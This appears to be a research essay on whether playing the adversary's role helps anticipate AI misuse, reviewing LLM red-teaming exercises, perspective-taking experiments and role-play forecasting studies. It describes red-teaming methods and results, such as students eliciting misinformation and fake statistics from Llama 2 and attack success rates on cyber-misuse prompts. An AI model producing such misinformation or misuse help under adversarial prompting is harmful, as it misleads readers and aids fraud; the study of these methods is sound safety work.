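# Does adopting the adversary's role help people anticipate AI misuse and failure?

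## What does it mean to adopt the adversary's role, and how would we know it worked?

Red teaming is the practice of having a group attack or challenge a system, plan or judgement on its owner's behalf. Armies took it up first, then intelligence agencies and computer security specialists. Since about 2023, companies that build large language models (the software behind chatbots) have used it, with encouragement from governments, to find out how a model can go wrong and how people might abuse it. Much of this work rests on the psychological assumption that someone who takes the attacker's part will notice things that a colleague working down a checklist or an expert giving an opinion would miss. The assumption is plausible, but it is an empirical claim and could be false.

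The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, describes a small, well-documented case in *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation*. On 25 October 2023 the Society and the non-profit Humane Intelligence had 40 postgraduate students of health and climate science attack Llama 2, a language model from Meta. Each student played two of four characters, one per session. The Good Samaritan spreads falsehoods while meaning well, the profiteer wants money, the attention hacker enjoys the disruption, and the coordinated influence operator runs campaigns to advance an agenda. One student playing the profiteer asked for an advert for "CleanTech Fuel", an oil derivative said to burn without harming the environment, and the model wrote one with made-up statistics. In two hours the students submitted more than 260 of the model's responses, most of which contained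 apparent misinformation. They did better in the three self-serving or malicious roles than as Good Samaritans.

The evidence that playing a villain helps is weak. The organisers gave each role its own tasks (profiteers had to come up with pseudo-scientific products, while Good Samaritans had to seek advice), and no group of students worked without a role, so nobody can separate the effect of the role from the effect of the task. The results also cover only what students could get out of Llama 2, so they don't establish whether real profiteers went on to do the same.

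### Four activities under one name

People use "red teaming" for at least four activities, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to the others.

The method that takes the least effort is for one analyst to think about what the adversary wants and believes, and predict a move from that. Researchers call this role thinking, and experiments have compared it with acting the conflict out. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) contains a worksheet for it, which lists the conditions, beliefs, motives and values that push the adversary towards a course of action in one column and those that hold it back in another. The aim is to prevent mirroring, the error of assuming that the other side thinks as one's own side does. The handbook's example is Pearl Harbor. American officials knew that Japan's leaders thought an attack risky and doubted that they could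 win a long war, so they assumed that Japan would not attack. Japan's leaders, for their part, expected the United States to accept the blow and negotiate.

How well adopting an adversary's role works presumably depends on who does it. A climate scientist in training, for example, may or may not think like someone who runs influence operations. *Red Team Methodology*, a guide from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, points out that a team able to model one adversary may be unable to model another, and that a client without explicit adversary models would never notice this limitation.

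Acting out a conflict adds an opponent who responds. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the red in "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. In a simulated interaction, people play the different sides and respond to one another until they reach a decision. The prediction comes from their exchange, so no participant has to work it out alone. Many exercises don't include an opponent who responds. RAND (2024), an American research institute, had teams of researchers play malign non-state actors planning a biological attack, and randomly assigned some teams a language model in addition to internet access. Each team wrote a plan but faced no defending team. The random assignment shows what the language model added but not what the role-playing added,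 because every team role-played.

Contrarian analysis doesn't require an opponent, and often the only role involved is that of dissenter. A devil's advocate argues against the accepted assessment regardless of personal belief. A red cell is a small team that writes from the adversary's point of view or against the accepted view, usually without attacking anything. The UK Ministry of Defence says people often confuse red cells with red teams. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, proposed a formal challenge mechanism for American analysts after the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. According to *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, nobody implemented it, though the lessons informed the Red Cell that the CIA set up after the attacks of September 2001. Davis and Arquilla, in *Thinking About Opponent Behavior in Crisis and Conflict*, consider the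 devil's advocate a familiar but often ineffective device and would prefer that analysts use at least two models of the opponent throughout the analysis.

Most people in AI now take adopting the adversary's role to mean attacking a live system. The practice came to AI through computer security. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators simulate attackers against classified systems, according to Majumdar and colleagues. The practice's meaning shifted when AI companies borrowed it, according to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, thousands of attendees tried to get eight language models to misbehave, for instance by confidently stating a wrong answer to a maths problem or revealing a (fake) credit card number. Typing such prompts is more like stress-testing software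 than breaking into a network. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), red teamers at outsourcing firms described their work as simulating adversaries to detect technical risks, while those at technology companies described something closer to interpreting and assessing a system's responses.

Live attacks do not require anyone to adopt a role. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 AI red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. Instructions to software agents typically opened by assigning a character and a goal, while instructions to people typically opened with an objective and often added rules about what not to do. A human red team may therefore find many problems without any perspective-taking. Taking on a character may even hold people back. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes a system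 that uses invented characters to generate attacks on a model. In its think-aloud study, 11 human red-teamers wrote such characters in both the first and the third person, and were more reluctant to escalate harmful content in the first person. The sample is small, but the result is evidence against the idea that identifying more closely with the attacker always helps.

### The rivals: checklists and experts

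To show that role-play helps, we need to compare it with another method, such as a checklist. People using a checklist go through fixed categories of threat or failure for each part of a system. STRIDE, a well-known example from software security, lists six kinds of threat. Users don't have to imagine an attacker, although some methods, such as persona non grata, start with an invented one. A checklist makes people examine dull components that someone playing an attacker might skip, but they tend to miss harms outside its categories, and the output can be very long. *Red Teaming for Program Managers*, a guide for people who commission security assessments, lists circumstances in which a red team is not the best choice, including when compliance testing would suffice and when a static model, testbench or tool could do the red team's job.

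Expert elicitation collects judgements or probabilities from specialists by a set procedure. An organiser might ask twenty fraud investigators to write down, privately, the chance that criminals will use cloned voices to rob a particular kind of bank customer within two years, and then combine the answers. This produces numbers that can be checked later, which role-play seldom does. But the experts answer only the questions they are given, so they may never assess a misuse that the organiser didn't think of. In practice, exercises can combine these methods. The Royal Society had a panel of health and climate scientists suggest scenarios before the students began, and one panel member proposed testing whether the model would cherry-pick favourable findings about a herbicide. When participants foresee a problem in such an exercise, it is hard to divide the credit between the expert who wrote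 the scenario and the student who played it.

### Misuse has an adversary, and many failures do not

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. A role-player can reason from that person's purpose. For example, a profiteer who wants sales needs a claim that buyers will believe, so he will ask for statistics. A failure path is a sequence of events by which a system causes harm, whether or not anyone intends it. When nobody intends the harm, the role-player has no purpose to reason from.

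The London exercise produced both. Under the Good Samaritan role, in which the player innocently asks to learn about a topic, Llama 2 gave the answer that long Covid does not exist. An honest question can lead to harm if the model gives a confident wrong answer and the reader trusts it. A student can play the honest reader, but the role gives little help in guessing which of the many possible honest questions will get a bad answer. Premortems, in which a team assumes that its plan has failed and writes down why, are one attempt to supply a starting point where there is no attacker. The distinction between misuse and malfunction is easy to lose in AI work because, as CSET points out, "AI safety" covers harm from either, so one team may have to look for both.

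### Measuring anticipation

Here, adopting the adversary's role counts as successful if the people who do it list, beforehand, the harms that later occur. Attack success rate, the share of attempts that draw a harmful output from a model, doesn't measure this. Feffer and colleagues showed how much that rate depends on the set-up. In their main experiment, with 22,500 automated attacks, they kept the attacking software fixed and varied only the instructions. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples of harm and lower when they defined the harm. Such a rate describes how a model responds to a particular kind of attack, but not whether anyone outside the experiment will attack it that way.

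Two ratios come closer to what an organisation wants to know. Recall is the share of actual events that someone had listed beforehand. Precision is the share of listed events that later happened. In an invented example, 25 kinds of misuse of a product come to light in the two years after its release. Before the release, one team had role-played attackers and another had worked through a checklist.

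| | Role-play | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Items listed | 40 | 200 |
| Later misuses caught | 15 | 20 |
| Recall | 15/25 = 60% | 20/25 = 80% |
| Precision | 15/40 = 37.5% | 20/200 = 10% |

Which team did better depends on how much effort it takes to examine an item. If *c* is that effort and *v* is the value, in the same units, of catching one kind of misuse in advance, then role-play is worth 15*v* − 40*c* and the checklist is worth 20*v* − 200*c*. The checklist is better when 5*v* is greater than 160*c*, that is, when catching one kind of misuse is worth more than the effort of examining 32 items. If a tester needs half a day per item, the checklist's 160 additional items take 80 working days, or 16 days for each of its five additional catches. That time is well spent if the misuse would let strangers empty bank accounts, but not if it would make a chatbot swear. If a script can test an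 item in five minutes, the additional items take a little over 13 hours in total, and the checklist is better for almost any misuse worth preventing.

The decision should be based on the 32 items the checklist needs for each extra catch beyond those role-play makes. The averages are misleading because they make the checklist look less than four times as demanding, at 10 items per catch compared with about 2.7 for role-play.

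Ranking matters when people cannot examine everything. If the organisation has staff to examine only 40 items, 40 drawn at random from the checklist would contain four real misuses on average, compared with 15 from role-play. But a good ranking could put all 20 of the checklist's hits in the top 40, and the checklist would then do better than role-play. The ranking criterion also matters. Ranking by frequency puts everyday fraud near the top, while ranking by severity favours things like help with a biological attack, which may never happen during the test period. Plain recall ignores both frequency and severity because it counts each kind of misuse once.

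Lead time is the interval between the listing of a misuse and its first occurrence. A warning written in March about something that begins in September gives six months, which is too short if the repair takes eight. The first occurrence is hard to date because most misuse stays hidden until somebody finds a trace of it. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analysed prompt logs that Talos, Cisco's security research arm, had collected from the machines of malicious users running AI tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. Such records are valuable, but investigators find them after the misuse has begun. If criminals start in June, a red team writes its warning in July and investigators discover the misuse in September, the warning appears to be two months early when it was a month late. Undetected misuse also distorts recall and precision, because it is left out of the recall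 calculation and any correct prediction of it counts against precision.

### Why scoring is hard

Whoever decides whether an old warning matches a later event usually knows what happened. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, measured how such knowledge affects judgement. He gave Israeli students a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing the result. Other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that reported one of the outcomes as true. The uninformed group put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, while students who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. False reports also raised estimates, from 21.3% to 38.4% for a Gurkha victory. In all 24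 such comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability when it was reported as true, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

Reading about an outcome changed how relevant the students found the evidence, as well as the probabilities they gave. On a seven-point scale, students who were told no outcome rated the relevance of the remark that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses at 4.28, while those who had read of a British victory rated it at 5.78. Similarly, a line on page 60 of a red team's report can seem more important after an incident.

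Asking people to set their knowledge aside barely helps. When Fischhoff told students to answer as if they did not know the result, the average shift was still 9.2 points, and when he asked them to guess the answers of other students who did not know, it was 8.7. Forecasters also cannot rely on memory. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) collected students' probabilities for possible outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao, and later asked them without warning to recall their own figures. After two weeks, 67% of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and after three to six months, 84% did. The bias was weaker for events they thought had not happened. Dated, written lists solve the memory problem but not the problem of interpretation, which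 arises easily, as the Pearl Harbor example shows. The UK Ministry of Defence argues that an understanding of the Japanese mindset would have led American officials to see an attack as more likely than their intelligence estimates suggested. That may be right, but whoever selected that piece of the Japanese mindset already knew about the attack.

A warning that prevents misuse can also remove the evidence that it was right. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts that criminals in the Cambodian town of Poipet had used for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams. OpenAI interrupted the campaign in progress, so there was misuse to record. If a red team's warning had led OpenAI to block these scams before anyone tried them, there would have been nothing to record, and the warning would have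 looked like a false alarm.

Repairs can have a large effect on the scores. Suppose that in the invented case the developer had fixed eight of the role-play team's 25 apparent false alarms, and that attackers would otherwise have exploited all eight. The team's true precision would be 23 out of 40, or 57.5%, and its recall 23 out of 33, or about 70%. But nobody can know what attackers would have done, and if a team claims credit for every repair, its claim can't be refuted. Logs of blocked attempts help somewhat, since they show that people tried. Systems without the repair also help, because the misuse may still occur there. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), an article from Scale AI, which sells such testing, reports that the leading open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) produced a violation on 44% of 1,849 prompts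 for cyber misuse, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16%. A misuse that one developer has blocked may therefore appear on a more permissive model, although nobody keeps central logs of how people use software on their own machines.

Vague predictions cause the opposite problem, because they are too easily counted as correct. "Criminals will use chatbots for fraud" fits everything that happened in Poipet. A scorer could count it as one hit, three hits or too obvious to count, and each choice would change recall and precision. In their experiment, Feffer and colleagues used increasingly specific levels of harm, from physical harm to loss of life to step-by-step instructions for making one named poison. A prediction as broad as the first can hardly fail, while one as narrow as the last can miss even if the forecaster had the right general idea. Oathout and colleagues advise testers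 to agree on what counts as a violation before testing starts. Predictions should likewise state who will do what, to whom, by what means and by when.

A probability given for a single event is hard to check. Fischhoff points out that no one could prove wrong a person who had put the chance of a nuclear war in the 1960s at 7%, or at 98.6%. Only an estimate of 100% could be proved wrong, because no such war happened. A forecaster who gives probabilities for a hundred events is easier to check, because about seven in every hundred events given a 7% chance should happen. For lists without probabilities, a scorer can mix the real incidents with invented ones that sound equally likely, then ask judges who don't know which are real to match them against the list. If a team's items match the invented incidents about as often as the real ones, its hits come from loose wording.

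## Is it enough to imagine the adversary, or must the conflict be acted out?

Role thinking means simply telling an analyst to think like the attacker. Researchers have tested this kind of instruction on two quite different tasks, working out what is in another person's mind and forecasting how a dispute will end, and in both it did little or nothing for accuracy. Had it made predictions more accurate, organisations would have little reason to pay for anything more elaborate.

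### Taking a perspective and getting one

Most people expect that telling someone to take another person's perspective will make their judgments of that person more accurate. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) gave 336 online workers a description of one of eight tests in which people judge what someone else thinks or feels. The workers then guessed whether people told to take the other person's perspective would score higher than people given no special instructions. About 68% expected the perspective-takers to score higher, 16% expected them to score lower, and the rest expected no difference. The researchers had initially expected much the same as the majority, and they ran 25 experiments partly because they kept looking for a situation in which perspective-taking helped.

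In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers. They named the emotions in photographs of faces and postures, picked the word that fitted a pair of eyes, sorted real smiles from fake ones, or decided whether someone in a video was lying. Some participants received standard instructions to adopt the other person's perspective, and others received none. Those who received the instructions took longer and reported trying harder to see the other side, but their scores were slightly lower, by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average. In the first experiment, participants without instructions identified 19.1 of 24 facial expressions correctly, compared with 17.9 for the perspective-takers. Results varied between experiments. Perspective-takers did clearly worse in one run of the fake-smile test but clearly better in a repeat.

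A photograph of a stranger gives a perspective-taker little information, so the next nine experiments used people who knew something about each other. Participants predicted how a spouse, a partner or someone they had just met would rate activities, films, jokes, works of art or statements of opinion. Again, the instruction to take the other person's perspective didn't help. The perspective-takers did slightly worse on one measure of accuracy, and the groups did not reliably differ on two others.

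One of these experiments came fairly close to a conflict. Pairs of MBA students acted out a performance review for 20 minutes, one as a manager who expected promotion and the other as a senior colleague who doubted it. Each then guessed how likely the other thought the promotion was. Students given the perspective-taking instruction were off by an average of 28 percentage points on one of the two estimates and 25 on the other, compared with 21 and 22 for students without it. Chance could explain both differences, but neither suggests that the instruction helped.

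Across all 25 experiments, perspective-taking lowered accuracy by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32). This is a small effect, meaning that a randomly chosen uninstructed participant would do better than a randomly chosen perspective-taker about 56% of the time.

The instruction did reduce one kind of error. In one test, a girl's sister moves her violin while she is outside, and participants estimate how likely the girl is to look in each of several boxes. Knowing where the violin really is tends to skew their estimates, but it did so less when they tried to take the girl's perspective. However, people who stop assuming that someone else thinks as they do must assume something else instead, and Eyal and colleagues found that the new assumption was no more accurate on the whole. In an earlier study that they cite, negotiators who took their opponent's perspective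 overestimated how selfish the opponent would be. The worksheet in the UK Ministry of Defence's handbook may therefore stop analysts from mirroring, as intended, and still leave them with a wrong picture of the adversary.

In the last experiment, the researchers compared perspective-taking with asking the other person directly, which they call perspective getting. They recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One member of each couple predicted the other's answers to 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Participants who used whatever strategy they liked got an average of 4.9 answers exactly right. Those who first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, as if they were the partner, got 4.0. Those who spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements got 8.6.

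Surprisingly, the participants barely noticed how much asking helped. The people who had asked their partner got more than twice as many answers right as the people who had imagined their partner's day, but they thought they had got 14.8 right, while the people who had imagined thought they had got 13.5. Likewise, an analyst who has spent an afternoon imagining a fraudster may feel about as confident as a colleague who has spent it reading a fraudster's messages.

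The benefit of asking was also narrow, since participants who could ask about only half of the statements improved only on that half. The statements came from a survey whose items were unrelated by design, so in ordinary life the answer to one question probably helps more with others. Still, defenders who study the prompt logs that Cisco's Talos collected from malicious users, which is about as close as they come to asking an attacker, may learn a good deal about those users' methods but little about anyone else's.

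These experiments are limited as evidence about adversaries because they measured guesses about feelings and preferences, mostly those of people with no reason to hide them, whereas a red team wants to know what someone will do. The comparison group also had to think about the other person, because the task required it. Eyal and colleagues point out that perspective-taking could still help people who would otherwise forget to consider the other side. A product team absorbed in its own launch may be in that position, and telling it to think like an attacker could bring out things it already knows about fraud, even if it learns nothing new. Epley and Eyal (2019), in *Through a looking glass, darkly*, conclude that perspective-taking is likely to improve accuracy only in very specific circumstances.

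### Role thinking about real disputes

Predicting what a group will decide in a dispute is closer to a red team's job than predicting a spouse's opinions. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked people to consider how the parties to nine real conflicts would see the situation and then to forecast the decision. The experts were 27 naval postgraduate students, who made 101 forecasts, and the novices were 103 second-year organisational behaviour students, who made 107.

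The naval students were right 31% of the time and the novices 33%, compared with 28% for random guessing. When groups of novices played the different sides in the same nine conflicts and interacted with one another, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

With about a hundred forecasts in each group, chance alone could move the percentages by about nine points either way, and by somewhat more for the naval students, because each of them made several forecasts. Role thinking might therefore improve on guessing by ten points, or not at all. It is very unlikely to match the 32-point improvement from acting the conflict out.

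### A simulated interaction, step by step

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, describes the procedure in enough detail for others to copy it. In one of his cases, nurses went on strike after their managers offered them a much smaller pay rise than they had already given to intensive care nurses and junior doctors. A government agency appointed a mediator. Green wrote an account of the dispute with the cooperation of the real negotiators. After the settlement, some of the nurses' team acted out the dispute from his materials, and the principal negotiator thought the account fair and accurate.

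In each group, two people represented management, two represented the union and one mediated. Participants read their roles before reading about the dispute. This order seems to matter. In a law case experiment that Armstrong (2001) cites in *Role Playing*, pairs who read their roles first reached different outcomes from pairs who read them afterwards. Someone who already thinks of herself as the union's negotiator will presumably read the pay figures as a negotiator would.

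The participants put on name badges and introduced themselves in character. The two sides then agreed on a time and place to meet, and could meet again as often as they liked. Green told them to improvise but stay in character and keep to the facts of the dispute. The mediators waited elsewhere, discussing how they might help, until their groups called for them. Green required any group without a settlement after 30 minutes to accept its mediator, to reproduce the effect of a new employment law.

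Most groups talked for 45 minutes to an hour. Each member then wrote down what the group had decided, choosing from three possible outcomes. If the group had run out of time, members wrote down what they thought it would have decided. Green ran 22 groups, and 18 of them (82%) ended with the same outcome as the real negotiators.

A forecaster uses the share of groups that reached an outcome as its probability, so 18 groups out of 22 gives 82%. Armstrong recommends about ten sessions, half with one written account of the situation and half with another, so that the wording of one account doesn't decide the result.

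Two of Green's groups, made up of people with relevant experience such as union negotiators and professional mediators, talked for an hour and a half without agreeing. Both count as correct because their members, when Green asked, named the real outcome as the likely one. These two forecasts are expert opinions rather than results of the exchange. Without them, the score is 16 out of 20, or 80%, so they make little difference.

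### The comparison with judgement and game theory

Green compared the role-players with two other kinds of forecaster. Some people, mostly students, read the same materials and chose the outcome they thought most likely, a method he calls unaided judgement. He also wrote to more than 500 specialists in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, and 21 of them sent forecasts. Some commentators suspected that the conflicts he had chosen were unsuitable for game theory. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had written about. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts in the combined data.

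| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand financial support from the government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to take over another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
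| Managers argue over buying new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

In Armstrong's (2002) *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, forecasts for the five original conflicts were correct 61% of the time with simulated interaction, 27% with unaided judgement and 28% when made by game theorists. Adding the three new conflicts barely changed these results. The effect is unusually large. According to Armstrong, averaging several forecasts, one of the more important forecasting techniques, reduces error by about 12%. Here the share of wrong forecasts fell from 69% to 38%, a reduction of 45%.

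This result also goes against what people expect. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, conflict managers and others how accurate each method would be. The median guesses were 30% for novices using their judgement, 40% for simulated interaction and 50% for game theorists. The respondents were about right on the novices, too pessimistic about simulated interaction and far too optimistic about the game theorists.

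Simulated interaction looks even more accurate when the sessions are pooled. If the forecaster takes the most common outcome for each conflict, simulated interaction gets seven of the eight right and the game theorists get three. Pooling can work even when most groups are wrong. In the telephone takeover, only four of the ten groups reached the real outcome, but it was still the most common one because the other six groups were divided among the remaining options. The pooled role-plays missed only the artists' protest, in which the government gave in completely, while the most common role-play outcome was that it gave in almost completely.

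Less common role-play results can be useful too. Armstrong describes a negotiation over royalties between a journal's owners and its publisher. Unaided judges put the chance of a cancelled contract at 12%, while 42% of role-plays ended in cancellation. Both methods made an agreement the more likely outcome, but the contract ended. Still, the role-plays would have given someone good reason to prepare for that. A red team usually wants this kind of warning more than a single best guess.

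### Why would acting it out help?

Armstrong explains the difference by the number of moves. To forecast a negotiation, a forecaster has to predict how one side will react to the other's proposal, how the other will react to that, and so on until they reach a decision. If the forecaster has an 80% chance of predicting each reaction correctly, the chance of getting four in a row right is about 41%, and the chance of getting six right is about 26%. People acting out the parts don't have this problem to the same degree, because each of them only has to respond to what the other side has just done.

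The explanation is plausible, but unlike people sitting alone with a description, role-players also read a full description of a role, spend up to an hour on the problem and talk to other people. Any of these differences could be responsible. However, an earlier study that Green cites found that giving role descriptions to unaided judges made no difference to their accuracy. In the combined data, game theorists who spent more than 40 minutes on a forecast did no better than the rest (30% correct, compared with 34%). Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports that collaboration did not appear to affect accuracy either. So extra information, time or discussion is probably not enough, at least when the forecasters are not playing roles.

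Another of Green's cases fits the explanation less well. In it, the board of a drug company had to decide what to do about a controversial product called Panalba. The consumers on the other side of the conflict were absent, so there were no moves and counter-moves between opponents. If these are what make role-play useful, it should have had little advantage here. But role-play was right 76% of the time, against 34% for unaided judgement, and this 42-point gap is larger than the average for the conflicts with two sides. The game theorists did best, at 84%.

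Playing a director alongside other directors evidently changed what people expected the board to do, even with no opponent. The role may have made the company's interests more vivid, or the directors may have talked one another into a decision that an outsider would have thought unlikely. The game theorists reached the right answer alone and without acting, perhaps because they assumed that the board would act in its own interest. Green suggests something similar, noting that the board behaved like the self-interested decision-makers of economic theory.

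The averages in the 2002 study depend on whether Panalba is included. With it, they were 64% for role-play, 37% for game theorists and 28% for unaided judgement. Armstrong excluded it because he had argued beforehand that role-play suits conflicts in which the parties interact, and without it the game theorists' average fell to 28%. His reason was principled, but he applied it after seeing the results.

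Imagining roles alone doesn't seem to help, and acting them out in a group does, but it's unclear how much of the benefit comes from the opponent's responses. An experiment could test this by having some groups negotiate with a live opponent and others with a fixed script that opens with the same demands. If both did equally well, the opponent's responses would not explain the benefit. Green and Armstrong's experiments don't include this comparison.

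### How far to trust the numbers

Green's combined data include 105 simulated interactions but only eight conflicts. Ten groups that act out the same takeover share one description and one real outcome, so for most purposes the sample size is eight. Simulated interaction beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the methods were equally good, this would happen about once in 256 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The size of the benefit is less certain. Its advantage over unaided judgement averaged 31 points but ranged from 11 in the telephone takeover to 60 in the appliance case. If the eight were a random sample of conflicts, the 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about 17 to 45 points.

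The researchers chose the conflicts rather than sampling them at random. Armstrong warned that researchers may pick past events because the outcomes were surprising, which would make ordinary judgement look bad. He and Green both checked for this by testing whether role-play had a bigger advantage in the conflicts that other forecasters found hard, and found that it did not. In the 2005 data, role-play produced 49% fewer errors than the game theorists in the four easier conflicts and 45% fewer in the four harder ones. This is somewhat reassuring, but every conflict in the set could still be unusual in some way that favours role-play.

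The lists of possible outcomes are a more serious weakness. Forecasters chose from between three and six options, and for six of the eight conflicts Green or Armstrong compiled the list after the dispute was over. Someone who knows the outcome is sure to include it, and may leave out others that seemed just as plausible at the time. In the two exceptions, the nurses' strike and the football dispute, simulated interaction beat unaided judgement by 18 and 47 points, on average about the same advantage as in the full set. Lists compiled afterwards therefore probably don't explain the difference between the methods, but they do make all the percentages higher than they would be for forecasters working without a list.

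Hindsight could also have affected the descriptions. Fischhoff's experiments showed that knowing an outcome changes which facts seem relevant, and the writer of a one-page summary must choose which facts to keep. But every forecaster read the same summary, so any hints in it were available to all of them.

Most of the evidence comes from Armstrong, who collected the earlier data, and his collaborator Green, who extended them. Armstrong discloses that he expected reviewers to reject Green's 2002 paper, so with the editor's permission he told Green that the journal would accept it if Green responded reasonably to their substantive concerns. Armstrong then published a favourable assessment of the paper in the same journal. This doesn't make the results wrong, and Armstrong asked for someone with more faith in game theory to repeat the work, but no outside team appears to have done so with real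 conflicts. The nearest independent experiment, *Wisdom of group forecasts* (Önkal, Sayım and Lawrence, 2012), compared groups with and without assigned roles, but the groups forecast sales, a task with no opponent who can respond.

Green has called for tests on disputes that are still open, which would remove several of these doubts. He describes one case in which a company used role-play before the event. When New Zealand split up its state electricity generator in 1999, a rival, Contact Energy, had its executives play the managers of the new firms in simulated trading. The players behaved so differently from how the executives expected real traders to behave that the company ignored the result. A Contact manager later said that events had matched the exercise. But he gave this account after the fact, and companies whose role-plays turned out to be wrong have less reason to report them.

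### Language models in the roles

Language models could make replication much easier. Green needed 110 people for the nurses' strike alone, while models can play the same five parts thousands of times. Before anyone uses these simulations as forecasts, they need to know whether models in a dispute behave as people do. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (November 2026) studies this question for group decisions. It compares how the same change in a scenario affects human and simulated groups, and checks whether simulated members disagree after discussion as much as people do.

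*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares models with human players in geopolitical simulations. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the human participants between about 25% and 54% of the time, depending on the model. Gemini had the highest agreement, but it fell to 33% in the second round. This is a bad sign for simulated interaction, because its supposed advantage lies in the later rounds, where one side responds to the other. If agreement in each round were independent, Gemini would match a human player in both rounds only 18% of the time. Agreement was also lower in competitive settings than in cooperative ones or crisis response, and misuse is highly competitive.

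Models can predict one another's actions fairly well. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 led opposing states in simulated nuclear crises and predicted each other's next action on a numbered scale of escalation. On that scale, 175 meant nuclear posturing and 850 meant a strategic nuclear threat. Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 consistently predicted less aggression than it met, and the models sometimes made their worst mistakes when the stakes were highest. Newer models may well predict better. But these models were predicting other models, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well they would predict a person.

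The same limitation applies to *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), in which models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing. Adding a third player raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points, which may or may not be true of governments. Models can also decide differently when a crisis simulation is reworded or simply run again, according to earlier findings cited in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). Human groups vary too, which is why Armstrong recommends ten sessions and two descriptions, but it would be wise to use many more descriptions with models.

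Old conflicts are also a poor test for models. Green changed the names in most of his cases and excluded anyone who recognised the real event. But a language model's training data may include newspaper reports about the telephone takeover or the Euphrates dispute, and the model could reproduce the outcome without revealing the source, or even being able to identify it. Unresolved disputes are therefore close to the only fair test when models play the roles.

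### From pay disputes to AI misuse

Even if the 62% is right, it applies to a particular kind of problem. The nurses' strike had two sides and a mediator, all of them known, who had to settle one question. AI misuse comes from a large, changing group of people the developer doesn't know. They don't negotiate with the developer or need to agree on anything, and the forecaster has no list of three possible actions to choose from.

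Armstrong expects role-play to work best when a few parties interact, and he gives an example with many. Since 1908, students at Washington and Lee University in Virginia have held mock conventions to predict whom the party out of office will nominate for president. The participants know who the candidates are, and they represent states, interest groups and politicians. Up to 1984, the conventions were right 13 times out of 18. But in the 12 contests for which opinion polls were also available, the conventions and the polls were each right eight times, so the role-play did no better than asking voters whom they preferred.

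The missing list of options is probably a bigger obstacle than the number of parties. In Green's experiments, forecasters chose from possibilities that someone else had thought of, whereas a red team has to think of them itself. Each simulated interaction produces one course of events, so the number of sessions limits how many kinds of misuse can come up. If a particular misuse has a 5% chance of coming up in any one session, it has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of coming up at least once in ten. Raising this to 90% would take 45 sessions. If none of the players knows that a certain trick is possible, it won't come up however many sessions they run. Language models make it easier to run many sessions, but the same limits apply.

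Typical behaviour is also less informative about misuse than about a pay dispute. Green's students could stand in for nurses and managers because most people in those positions would have acted in roughly similar ways. Casting made little difference either. In the steel case, he gave the chairman's role to "natural leaders" in eight groups and assigned it at random in nine others, and each set produced five correct forecasts. With misuse, a few unusual people may do most of the damage. If one user in 100,000 would think of a certain abuse, a product with ten million users has a hundred such people, while a team of 40 role-players, the number in the Royal Society's exercise, has about a 0.04% chance of including one. The team can improve its odds by recruiting people who know how fraudsters or hackers work, but then any success may owe more to their knowledge than to the role-playing.

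Some parts of the problem do resemble Green's conflicts. A developer that has found a group of scammers and closed its accounts has a known opponent whose next move it wants to predict. One team could play the group in Poipet whose accounts OpenAI banned, and another could play OpenAI. Ten runs might show whether the scammers tend to open new accounts, move to an open-weight model or go back to writing their own messages. Armstrong expects role-play to do well when two parties have opposed aims and respond to each other, as they do here. Nobody has checked whether it does well for scammers, and the players would have to learn from people who have investigated such a group what it can afford and whom it can hire.

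## What is the record of red cells in intelligence and security?

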